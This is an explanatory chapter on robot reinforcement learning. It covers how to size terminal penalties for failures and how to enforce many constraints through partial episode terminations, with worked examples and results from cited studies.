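The designer can discourage the arm from crushing the cube by adding a *terminal penalty*, a one-off negative reward at a terminal failure. Designers often choose its size by feel. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small car to drive out of tight spaces, with rewards of +500 for escaping, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. They wanted safety to outweigh the small rewards for movement at each step. A short calculation can replace some of the guesswork.

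### The best doomed path and the worst safe one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large the penalty must be if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose every ordinary step earns a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, counting the unsafe action itself, whatever the robot does next. After failing, the robot stays in the failed state forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

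At best, a robot that takes the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ on each of the $H$ steps and then starts paying. Its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^{H} C}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, a robot that stays safe earns $r_{\min}$ forever, which returns $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always the better choice if the first return is lower than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

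$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

A penalty of $C$ at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of $C/(1-\gamma)$, so a single penalty of that size has the same effect. With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 10$, $\gamma^{H}$ is about 0.904, so $C$ must exceed 0.106 and the single penalty must exceed 10.6.

| Ordinary rewards | Failure within | One-off penalty must exceed |
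|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 step | 1.0 |
| 0 to 1 | 10 steps | 10.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 steps | 173 |
| 0 to 1 | 600 steps | about 41,500 |
| −1 to 0 | 10 steps | 111 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 10 steps | No penalty needed |

Thomas and colleagues count $H$ from the first state in which failure is unavoidable, so their count leaves out the reward for the unsafe action. With $H$ counted this way, the exponent should be $H+1$, and the figures of 10.6, 173 and 111 become 11.7, 176 and 112. Most software also applies the penalty on the step that enters the failed state, one step earlier than the derivation assumes, so the penalty can be 1% smaller. Both corrections are usually smaller than the error from a designer's guess at $H$.

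Negative rewards need a much larger penalty because a robot that stays safe can collect a total as low as −100, and failing ends the negative rewards. If the arm receives −1 on every step whatever it does, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are both −1 and the bound is 100 for any $H$. This matches the penalty of 100 that made crushing the cube no better than never finishing.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports what can happen when failure stops the per-step penalties. An arm had to reach a goal among pillars, and its reward at each step included a penalty for distance from the goal and a fixed penalty for time. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy without an extra safety term eventually collided in every attempt. The final design lets the arm pass through the simulated pillars and gives it a penalty of 0.2 for each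 step inside one. If the early runs used a similar penalty for collisions, it was far too small to outweigh the per-step penalties that the arm avoided by colliding.

When every safe step earns enough reward, losing future reward deters failure without a separate penalty. For $H = 10$, this happens once the lowest safe reward is about a tenth of the highest. Some simulated benchmarks rely on this. The four-legged Go1 robot in *SafeExplorer* (2026) gets no penalty for failing, whereas designers tune penalties by hand in the tasks that *Trajectory First* (2025) and other robot-learning papers use. Go1's reward never falls below zero, so the robot can't gain by ending an episode early. The Ant robot in *SafeExplorer* also receives its usual bonus of 1 on the step where it fails.

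### Why a finite penalty is enough

The bound uses the worst case for every reward. Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for robots that fail within some maximum time once failure is unavoidable. For these robots, there is a finite penalty $p^{*}$ above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state. Such a policy is also the best among those that never fail. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimum, because these policies never incur it.

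In continuous time, their threshold is

$$p^{*} = \left(R\,\tau - V_{\min}\right)e^{T/\tau} - R\,\tau$$

$R$ is the highest reward rate available once failure is unavoidable, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. $T$ is the longest time to failure. The planning horizon $\tau$ is about 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The exponential term doubles with every 69 steps, or seven seconds, added to the time to failure.

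The drone over the lake crashes 600 steps after failure becomes unavoidable, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty needs to be about 41,500. If the failure test is based on the battery charge instead of the crash, a penalty just above 1 is enough.

A longer planning horizon also lowers the bound when failure takes many steps. Raising the drone's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the bound from 41,500 to about 820. But with rewards from −1 to 0 and failure within ten steps, the same change raises the bound from 111 to about 1,010, because the robot now gives more weight to the future negative rewards it would receive by staying safe.

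Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, penalize risky actions before a failure happens. A classifier estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure, and each step's reward falls by that probability times a factor $\lambda$. Suppose the risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and the designer treats a risk above 0.5 as unsafe. If rewards range from 0 to 1, their formula gives a minimum $\lambda$ of 5.3. With negative rewards, the $\lambda$ it gives can be too low, because the formula compares safe and unsafe paths only over those 100 steps, while the safe robot keeps receiving negative rewards after the unsafe one has stopped.

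### Four rewards for a satellite

Massiani and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. It fails if its distance from the planet drops to 1 or reaches 15, and it should settle at a distance of 10. The model has few enough states that a computer can calculate every value exactly. They tried four reward functions, all with a discount factor of 0.6.

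| Reward | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at the target distance, 0 elsewhere | Anything above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is within 1 of the target, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |
| 0 everywhere | Anything above 0 |

With the first reward, a satellite that is bound to fail can't earn anything, so it has no reason to enter such a state. The second also pays a satellite that passes the target distance too fast to stop. The third charges a satellite for braking, even when braking would save it. With the fourth, only the penalty affects the return, so any size is enough. (That 111 appears both here and in the earlier table is a coincidence, since the discount factors differ.)

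The cube task resembles the first case, because an arm that is bound to fail can't earn the +1 and no safe state has a negative value. In theory, any positive penalty is enough. But if the designer added a reward for bringing the cube near the mark, the arm would also earn it when the cube slid past the mark towards the edge. The penalty would then have to outweigh that reward.

### Letting the learner work out the penalty

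A designer rarely knows all the quantities in these formulas before training, so Thomas and colleagues recalculate $C$ after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Their method also learns a model of the robot's movements and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, so the learner can train on predicted failures before they happen. They tested the method on four simulated robots after removing the survival bonuses. Its returns were similar to or better than those of several methods that learn without such a model, and it had a fraction of their safety violations.

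Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes failure as unlikely as possible, whatever the rewards for the task. In their setting there is no discounting, and every policy they consider eventually reaches an ending. They set the reward for failure just below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to reach a terminal state from any state. $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have deterministic results and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random, so a noisier task needs a larger penalty. In the simplest example, each step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. The failure reward has to be below −2, or the robot will take the shorter route to the unsafe state.

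Their further claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour for every reward function is too strong. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, with a reward of 1 behind the safe door and 0 behind the unsafe one. It chooses the safe door without any penalty, although the formula gives a penalty of 1.

Since $D$ and $K$ are hard to measure, the learner estimates the penalty from its own values. It records the lowest and highest value estimates it has produced, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and gives each failure a reward of

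$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ V_{\min}-V_{\max}\right\}$$

After the arm's first success, the highest value is at least 1 and the lowest is about 0, so the reward for crushing a cube is −1. Once the estimate for a state just before a crush falls to −1, the reward for the next crush is −2. The penalty keeps growing as long as the arm reaches states where its value estimates predict failure, and it never shrinks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this growth to deal with random accidents.

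They tested the method in a small grid where the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava, with a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. Small fixed penalties led to more failures and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced the two well. In a harder simulation, a robot had to drive to a goal among hazards. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures than an ordinary algorithm and two that limit violations separately, but its returns were lower. The ordinary algorithm received only −1 for a collision, so a larger fixed penalty might have narrowed the difference in failures.

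Zhao and colleagues avoid this calculation by subtracting a fixed offset from a humanoid's estimated value when it falls. An ordinary penalty has to be lower than the value of every state where the robot might fail, and those values change during training. A penalty set relative to the current estimate changes with them. Because Zhao and colleagues also rescale rewards to a standard size, they could use the same offset of 5 for all their tasks.

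### When the robot can't rule out failure

The theorem doesn't apply to a real arm, because a real arm can always fail by chance. The size of the penalty then determines how much reward is worth giving up to make failure less likely, and there may be no size beyond which raising it stops changing the best behaviour.

Suppose that each time the arm tries to place the cube, it either succeeds on the 60th step, for a discounted reward of 0.55, or crushes the cube on the 50th. If it doesn't touch the cube, it gets no reward. The table shows how often the arm must succeed for trying to have a higher expected reward than leaving the cube alone.

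| Penalty for a crushed cube | Success rate above which trying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.1% |

With a penalty of 100 for failure, an arm that succeeds in 98% of its attempts earns more reward on average by never touching the cube. Massiani and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a robot has no state in which it is certain to stay safe, and suggest limiting the risk of failure separately rather than through the penalty.

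Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, are more optimistic about large penalties. They study planning problems in which the agent may get stuck in a state from which it can't reach its goal. They prove that above some finite penalty, the best policies are those with the highest chance of reaching the goal and, among these, the lowest cost. In one example, one route costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 but has a 50% chance of getting stuck. Both have an expected cost of 3 when the penalty is 4, so the sure route is better only if the penalty is higher. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but 500 was enough in all their test problems.

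In the problems that Kolobov and colleagues study, an agent that never reaches its goal is penalized as much as one that gets stuck. The arm, by contrast, can stand still without penalty, so a large penalty for crushing cubes makes it avoid crushing them, but not necessarily by placing them.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random outcomes, but it doesn't work as written. An action counts as unsafe if its risk of eventual failure is at least $p$, and failure then has to follow within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. The penalty formula divides by $q\gamma^{H}-p$, which must be positive, but they also note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, which makes the divisor negative. No penalty could guarantee in general that a robot prefers safe actions to unsafe ones, since the robot would have to prefer a risk just below $p$ to one just above it, however much more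 reward the riskier action brought.

Some learning algorithms add randomness of their own. Soft actor-critic, which engineers often use for robots, rewards a policy for varying its actions, and a setting called the temperature controls the size of that reward. Every action keeps some chance of being chosen. If two actions differ in value by 1, the policy picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices at a temperature of 0.1, but in 27% of choices at a temperature of 1.

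Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes a policy trained with a variety bonus completely safe. A large enough penalty does make the policy's most likely action safe in every viable state, so the designer can run the robot on those actions after training. The penalty required increases with the temperature. The bonus also steers the robot away from places where few actions are safe, and the trained policies coped better with disturbances. But with a penalty of 500 and a high temperature, some training runs of the one-legged Hopper produced a robot that stood still.

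### What an oversized penalty does to learning

Even where a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, it can keep the learner from finding that policy, because rare, large penalties make values hard to estimate. Suppose the arm crushes the cube in 1% of attempts from some state, and the learner must estimate the state's value to within about 0.05, the gap between the neighbouring states in the earlier example. Averaging over about four attempts brings the typical error down to that size if the penalty is 1, but it takes about 40,000 attempts if the penalty is 100.

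Learners that use neural networks usually minimise the squared error of their value estimates, so an error of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 1. With a large penalty, a few failures can dominate an update and distort the estimates for similar but safe states.

*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found this kind of distortion with large per-step speed penalties in two tasks, balancing a two-link pendulum and steadying a robot arm at a target. Value errors were much larger without a cap on the penalty. The pendulum's learned values were correctly highest around the upright position with the cap, but formed a fragmented pattern without it. These diagnostic tests used a single random seed. The penalties didn't end the episode, but a large terminal penalty enters the same squared error.

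Teams trained with a large terminal penalty were slower than teams trained with none in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), where agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. Over 30 training runs for each design, teams took an average of about 106 steps with a large penalty for unsuccessful attempts. They took 28 with no penalty, and so no incentive to finish in the right place, and 18 with a penalty that the algorithm adjusted during training.

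Oversized penalties also discourage exploration. An untrained arm that touches the cube will often crush it, and if the penalty for this is 100, the arm soon learns to keep away and never discovers how to grip gently. *Trajectory First* reproduced the problem in a task where a robot had to press a button. Under a much larger collision penalty, a standard method for finding varied solutions produced policies that never touched the button. The researchers' own method first searched for whole movements that worked and started training from those. All of its policies pressed the button under the same penalty, so the reward still allowed a solution that the standard method had failed to find.

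Thomas and colleagues saw a milder version of the trade-off. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations during training but slowed progress on the task. Slower progress may be acceptable for a robot that trains on real hardware. In simulation, crushing a cube does no real damage, so the designer can accept more failures early on.

### Choosing and adjusting the number

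The designer should start with the failure test, because moving it closer to the point of no return reduces the minimum penalty needed without harming the task. The designer should then check the rewards. Any reward that a robot can still collect past that point, and any negative reward that a safe robot receives, raises this minimum. Removing or shrinking such terms is usually better than increasing the penalty.

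To use the bound as a starting point, the designer needs to estimate the highest reward on a path to failure, the lowest return from staying safe, and the longest time to failure in steps. A penalty slightly above the bound allows for errors in these estimates. If the bound is zero or less, as for the cube, a penalty about as large as the success reward keeps all values on a similar scale.

If the robot still fails after training, the penalty may not be at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, demonstrates a way to check this on a small grid with a goal and several pits. Exact calculations with different rewards showed that falling into a pit is the best policy only when the reward for it exceeds about 7.8. With a pit reward of 5, the trained agent still ended up in a pit, although going to the goal was worth 6.4 and the pit only about 4. The agent failed because it settled on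 the pit before exploring enough, not because the rewards were wrong. A designer can run the same check on a simplified version of a robot task with a few hundred states.

During training, it helps to plot successes, terminal failures and attempts that end in neither as separate curves, because the average return alone can hide a change from one kind of failure to another.

| What the plots show | Likely cause | What to change |
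|---|---|---|
| The robot fails sooner and sooner | Failing returns more than continuing | Remove per-step costs or raise the penalty |
| Failures disappear, and so do successes | The penalty outweighs the robot's current chance of success | Lower the penalty, or start from easier positions or demonstrations |
| Value errors jump after each failure | The penalty is far larger than the other rewards | Test for failure earlier and reduce the penalty |
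| Doubling the penalty no longer reduces failures | The robot can't foresee or prevent the rest | Improve the sensors or the grip, and keep the penalty as it is |

For the arm, a penalty of 1 is a reasonable initial value. It makes crushing the cube worse than standing still, but trying has a higher expected return than standing still once the arm succeeds slightly more often than it crushes the cube. In the first stage of training, the arm may need easier starting positions to succeed that often.

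Once the arm succeeds in most attempts, the designer can raise the penalty towards the real cost of a failure. If a crushed cube costs as much as 20 successful placements are worth, the matching penalty is about 18, because the crush comes ten steps earlier than the success and is discounted less. With that penalty, trying is better for the arm than not trying only if it succeeds in more than 95% of attempts. The designer should therefore raise the penalty in steps, wait until the arm is above that level before using the full penalty, and go back one step if the arm stops reaching for the cube.

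## Handling many constraints with partial terminations

The arm's failure condition has three clauses, and meeting any of them ends the episode. Most robots have many more limits, on the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, on contact forces and on posture. A limit that the robot should respect at every step or on average is called a *constraint*. A designer could give each constraint its own penalty, but would then have to tune dozens of penalties against the reward and each other. Alternatively, the designer can use the stopping rule, so that a robot that breaks a limit loses some or all of its future reward.

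### Ending all reward at the first violation

The simplest version treats every violation as a terminal failure. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this rule in general form. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards. The original problem has a reward to maximise and a separate constraint that limits violations. The early-terminated version drops the separate constraint and instead sends the robot to a terminal state, with a one-off reward $r_e$, when it breaks the limit.

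The two problems provably have the same best policy if $r_e$ is low enough and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The rule amounts to one large terminal penalty shared by all the constraints.

Ending episodes early can also save training time, because the robot doesn't explore states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the reward lost during learning, and ending episodes early roughly halves that bound in a maze of 256 squares where half are lava. But the rule also confines an untrained robot to a small region around its starting position, so it has to cope with states it has seldom seen. To help the robot apply what it has learned to these states, they add a network that summarises its last few steps. In a maze with lava, their method succeeded in all ten cases on an easy layout and eight out of ten on a hard one. The same learning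 algorithm without the summary succeeded in two out of ten on each.

The rule does not make training itself safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it ends an episode only after the robot has broken the limit. To prevent violations, their own method estimates how close each possible action would come to the limit and allows only actions that stay within it even at the edge of the estimate's margin of uncertainty. If the estimated force of a press by the arm were 34 N, give or take 8 N, the method would forbid it under a 40 N limit because the force could reach 42 N. When no action is allowed, the robot makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty, which is larger when the estimate is more certain. Wachi and colleagues report no violations during training in a grid world and simulated navigation tasks. The method requires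 an emergency stop that always works and returns the robot to a safe starting state, and some robots, such as a drone in flight, have no such stop.

### Why the rule fails with dozens of limits

In the maze, the robot can take many steps before it touches lava. But an untrained walking robot breaks at least one limit on almost every step. Suppose it has 60 limits and breaks each one on 5% of steps, independently of the others. Then it stays within all 60 on only about 4.6% of steps ($0.95^{60}$), and hardly any attempt lasts long enough to earn a reward.

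In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motors, under more than 60 constraints. When any violation ended the reward, the simulated robot learned nothing and scored zero. They suggest that the robot was always breaking some limit at the start of training and so never received any feedback.

The rule also gives a robot no reason to partly reduce a violation. If the motor torque limit is 3 Nm, lowering the torque from 5 Nm to 4 Nm gains the robot nothing, because either value ends the reward.

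### Cutting off a fraction of future reward

CaT (Constraints as Terminations) cuts future reward by a fraction $\delta$, between 0 and 1, when the robot violates a constraint. The fraction grows with the size of the violation, and the simulation continues. The fraction can also be read as the probability that the reward stops at this step, since both interpretations give the same expected return.

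For constraint $i$, let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it is within the limit. Let $c_i^{\max}$ be a running estimate of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ a cap that the designer chooses. Then

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. Dividing by the largest recent excess removes the units, so the same formula can compare newtons with radians per second.

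Suppose one of Solo-12's motors reaches 3.6 Nm, which is 0.6 Nm over its 3 Nm limit, and the largest recent excess is 2.4 Nm. The current excess is a quarter of the largest. With a cap of 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the robot loses 6.25% of its reward from this step on. If the same violation occurs at every step, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.9375, or about 0.928. This shortens the planning horizon from 100 steps to about 14, less than 0.3 seconds at 50 decisions a second.

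With the same settings, $\delta$ is about 0.21 at 5 Nm and 0.10 at 4 Nm, so the robot now has an incentive to reduce a violation even before it is back within the limit.

After each batch of training data, the program updates the running maximum:

$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau)\,\big(\text{largest } c_i^+ \text{ in the batch}\big)$$

The decay rate $\tau$ is a number below 1. If it is 0.95 and the worst excess in the next batch is 1.4 Nm, the running maximum falls from 2.4 to 2.35 Nm. As the robot improves, the same excess becomes a larger share of a smaller maximum, so enforcement becomes stricter during training. Once the maximum has fallen to 0.6 Nm, a torque of 3.6 Nm gives the full 0.25. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that using each batch's maximum directly was slightly less stable, which makes sense because the single worst of about 98,000 steps in their batch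 would set the scale.

Because the formula takes the largest value across constraints instead of adding them up, a designer can add a new limit without retuning the old ones. However, smaller violations have no effect while a larger one persists. If excess torque gives 0.0625 and excess joint speed gives 0.05, slowing the joint doesn't help the robot until it has reduced the torque.

### The lines that change

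Designers can add the method to an existing learning algorithm with a few lines of code. Chane-Sane and colleagues used PPO:

```
repeat:
    collect a batch of steps with the current policy
    delta  = largest over i of cap[i] * clip(excess[i] / recent_max[i], 0, 1)   # new
    reward = reward * (1 - delta)                                               # new
    done   = delta                                                              # new
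    update the policy with PPO
```

(One sentence in *CaT* describes multiplying the reward by $\delta$. The paper's own listing has $1-\delta$, which is correct.)

The switch in the value update, which was 0 or 1 for ordinary endings, now takes values in between:

$$\text{target} = (1-\delta)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

A library that stores the termination flag as true or false needs a small change to accept a fraction. The scene does not reset when $\delta$ is above zero, so the robot continues from its state after the violation and can practise recovering.

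Rewards should never be negative under this method, because a robot that expects its future rewards to total less than zero gains by cutting them off. A penalty for motor power causes the same problem on a smaller scale, since the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks the penalty whenever the robot is breaking a limit.

### Hard and soft limits

The cap determines how strictly the method enforces each constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for events that should never happen, such as a collision of Solo-12's body or knees, and for foot forces above 50 N. They call these constraints *hard*. All other constraints are *soft*, with a cap that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The low initial cap lets the robot explore before enforcement becomes stricter. When they tried a cap of 1 for every constraint from the start, the robot again scored zero.

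A "hard" constraint, with a cap of 1, removes all future reward only if the violation is at least as large as the running maximum. A yes-or-no event such as a collision always meets this condition. But if a foot presses with 55 N, which is 5 N over its limit, and the largest recent excess is 50 N, $\delta$ is only 0.1 and the robot keeps 90% of its future reward. If any excess is unacceptable, as with the force that could crack the cube, an ordinary terminal failure is safer.

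Even a large violation of a soft limit reduces the arm's expected return only modestly. The arm's only reward is the +1 for success, so each step of delay reduces its expected return by 1%. A single step at $\delta = 0.0625$ reduces it as much as a delay of about six and a half steps, and a single step at the cap of 0.25 reduces it as much as a delay of about 29 steps. Under this objective, the arm should exceed the limit if doing so saves more time than that. Small remaining violations are therefore part of the best policy, and more training will not remove them.

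### Results on a four-legged robot

In simulation on flat ground, partial termination earned an average total reward of 682.9 over four training runs, with at least one motor above its torque limit 0.5% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues also tested their own reproduction of a method that adds penalties for violations to the learning objective. It earned 593.2, with at least one motor above its limit 8% of the time. To make it train reliably, they had to group similar constraints together and turn two of them into rewards. Both methods had the same fixed amount of training, and the penalty method might have caught up with more.

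They then trained policies for rough terrain and ran them on the real robot. In one version, the robot earned reward for matching a commanded speed. In another, the speed command was itself a constraint, which the robot violated if its speed was off by more than 0.2 m/s. Both versions applied style constraints, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. A third version applied them everywhere. Each success rate for a single obstacle comes from 40 attempts.

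| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | High platform | Average | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The gap between the first two versions comes mostly from the sideways stairs, which the robot often would not climb when speed was a reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that making speed a constraint led the robot to take more risks, which would also explain why it broke the torque limit more often.

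The third version requires the robot to keep its body level even when climbing a platform as high as its own body. The robot can't make that climb without tilting, so the constraint is badly placed and conflicts directly with the task. The robot also exceeded its torque limit more often than in the other versions, perhaps because only the worst violation counts at any moment.

Cameras around the course tracked the robot's position, and a program looked up the height of the ground on a known map. The robot did not sense the terrain itself.

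### What partial termination optimises

Chane-Sane and colleagues justify their formula mainly by its simplicity and results. Milosevic and colleagues work out what problem such methods solve. In their framework, *stochastic decision horizons*, each step has a continuation probability $\alpha$, which is 1 if the robot respects every limit and lower otherwise. In Constraints as Terminations, $\alpha$ is $1-\delta$. The learner then uses a scaled reward and a scaled discount factor:

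$$\tilde r = \alpha\, r, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \gamma\,\alpha$$

As before, the ordinary discount factor amounts to a $1-\gamma$ chance that each step is the last, so the attempt stops at a random time. Violations add a second random process, in which the robot "survives" each step with probability $\alpha$. Milosevic and colleagues show that the scaled reward and discount correspond to a constrained problem in which the robot maximises the reward it collects at the random stopping time, counting only attempts that have survived until then. The probability of surviving until then must be at least $\rho$.

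For a robot that never breaks a limit, that probability is 1. If $\alpha$ is the same at every step, it is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}{1-\gamma\alpha}$$

With the torque violation from the example, where $\alpha$ is 0.9375, this is only 13%.

A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to add the constrained quantity to the objective, multiplied by a weight $\eta$, and raise $\eta$ until the constraint holds. Here, this is the same as adding $\eta$ to the reward at every step. The robot receives this constant only while it survives, so adding it encourages the robot to survive.

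Suppose a careful policy earns 0.5 per step and never breaks a limit, while a rough one earns 5 per step with $\alpha$ at 0.9375 throughout. Averaged over the random stopping time, the careful policy scores 0.5 and the rough one 0.13 × 5, or 0.65, so the learner prefers the rough one. Adding a constant of 0.5 to every step's reward raises the careful policy's score to 1.0 and the rough one's to about 0.72, so the learner now prefers the careful one. The constant makes the constraint stricter without changing any limit or cap, and there is only one constant to adjust however many limits the robot has.

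This remedy suits tasks without a natural end, such as walking. In the cube task, it would encourage hovering, so the designer would have to raise the caps instead.

### Walking with 90 muscles

Milosevic and colleagues applied the framework to three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward at each step was 1 minus a measure of muscular effort. The 1 already served as a constant reward for survival, so they didn't need to tune $\eta$. The limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the ground, which could not exceed 1.3 times body weight.

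They set the continuation probability to

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots)}$$

where each $c$ is the size of one violation. This formula adds violations together, so reducing a small one helps even when a larger one persists. They raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps, much as Chane-Sane and colleagues raise their caps. At 0.2, a total violation of 0.5 gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90. Their learning algorithms reuse stored experience, so the program recalculates $\alpha$ for old steps with the current $\lambda$.

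The experiments compared partial termination with an established method that adjusts the weight of an effort penalty during training. Each method was scored by the share of the walking cycle in which the simulated body moved within the normal human range, which neither method optimised directly. The best scores of the two methods were within two percentage points of each other on all three bodies. On the body with 90 muscles, partial termination reached its best score after 21 million steps and the other method after 90 million. That gap may overstate the difference in speed, because each figure marks a single peak in an average of three training runs. Partial termination also had smoother training curves on all three bodies, which is better evidence that it is easier to train.

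A high probability of survival doesn't guarantee that the average total violation stays within a budget. An attempt with an enormous total violation can lower the probability of survival no more than losing that attempt altogether would, but it can raise the average total without limit. In tests on eight simulated tasks whose limits were budgets, the method often reduced violations substantially while keeping competitive rewards. In one task, where a car has to press buttons, a version with a fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward. The next section covers methods designed for budgets.

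### Two lunar robots and a speed limit

Later studies show that how often a robot commits small violations depends on whether its task can be done comfortably within the limits. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used Constraints as Terminations to train a four-legged robot with an arm on its back in simulated lunar gravity. The robot had to bring its gripper to a given position and orientation within ten seconds. It never broke a hard limit in 4,096 test episodes, and its average position error was 4 cm. The soft limit it broke most often was a maximum body speed of 0.25 m/s, which it exceeded 0.08% of the time.

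The follow-up, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), kept the same speed limit, its final cap of 0.25 and the same ten seconds. The average error fell to 3.2 cm, and there were again no hard violations in 5,000 episodes, but the robot now exceeded the speed limit 11.58% of the time.

The most likely reason is the distance to the target. Targets were at most 1.2 m away along the ground in the first study and up to 2.5 m away in the second. At the limit of 0.25 m/s, a robot covers 2.5 m in ten seconds, so it could reach the farthest targets only by moving at that speed the whole time. The researchers accept the violations as the intended compromise between the task and a soft limit. A designer who wanted the robot to obey the limit could allow 15 seconds, which would only require more simulation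 time.

The second study also tested whether the constraints had any effect. The table shows the share of time the robot spent beyond four of its soft limits.

| Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Feet slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

Without the soft constraints, the robot still followed its targets about as well, so the reward alone provided no incentive to protect its knees. These percentages measure how long violations last but not how large they are, so a second at 0.26 m/s counts the same as a second at 1 m/s.

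Both studies avoid penalties by turning costs into positive rewards, as Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest for balancing tasks. For example, the reward for motor power $P$ is proportional to $e^{-P/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a constant on the scale of typical power use. Because the rewards are positive, a violation can only reduce them.

### When one scale has to serve two phases

The running maximum causes problems when the same limit matters in different ways at different stages of a task. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found this in a simulation where a two-armed spacecraft approaches a tumbling cube of debris, presses on it from both sides and stops its rotation.

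While its arms hold the cube, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 m/s. During the approach, it has to move at about 0.1 m/s. If the tight limit applied throughout, every approach would exceed it by 0.09 m/s, and that would become the running maximum. A drift of 0.02 m/s during the capture, which is twice the limit, would then give

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03$$

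The limit would have almost no effect in the phase it was meant for.

The researchers solve this with two constraints, each with its own running maximum. A loose limit of 0.08 m/s always applies, and the tight limit applies only while the arms are touching the cube. Because the tight limit now excludes the approach, the largest recent excess over it is about 0.01 m/s, and the same drift gives a $\delta$ of about 0.5. Part of this increase comes from raising the cap to 0.5 for the tight limit. With the old cap, $\delta$ would be 0.25, still nine times as high as before.

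They also applied the limit on the cube's own rotation only after contact. The spacecraft can't influence that rotation before then, so a limit that always applied would cut its reward from the first step.

The trained policy captured and stopped the cube in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. A policy trained with a single constraint, whose limit switched from 0.08 to 0.01 m/s on contact, succeeded in only 23.8%. The paper attributes the gap to the shared running maximum. But the switching limit should have made the problem milder than in the calculation above, because an approach at 0.1 m/s exceeds the pre-contact limit by only 0.02 m/s. By the same formula, $\delta$ would be about 0.13 instead of 0.03. Something else may have contributed, such as variation between training runs. Splitting the constraint is still sensible, since it adds only one more term to the formula.

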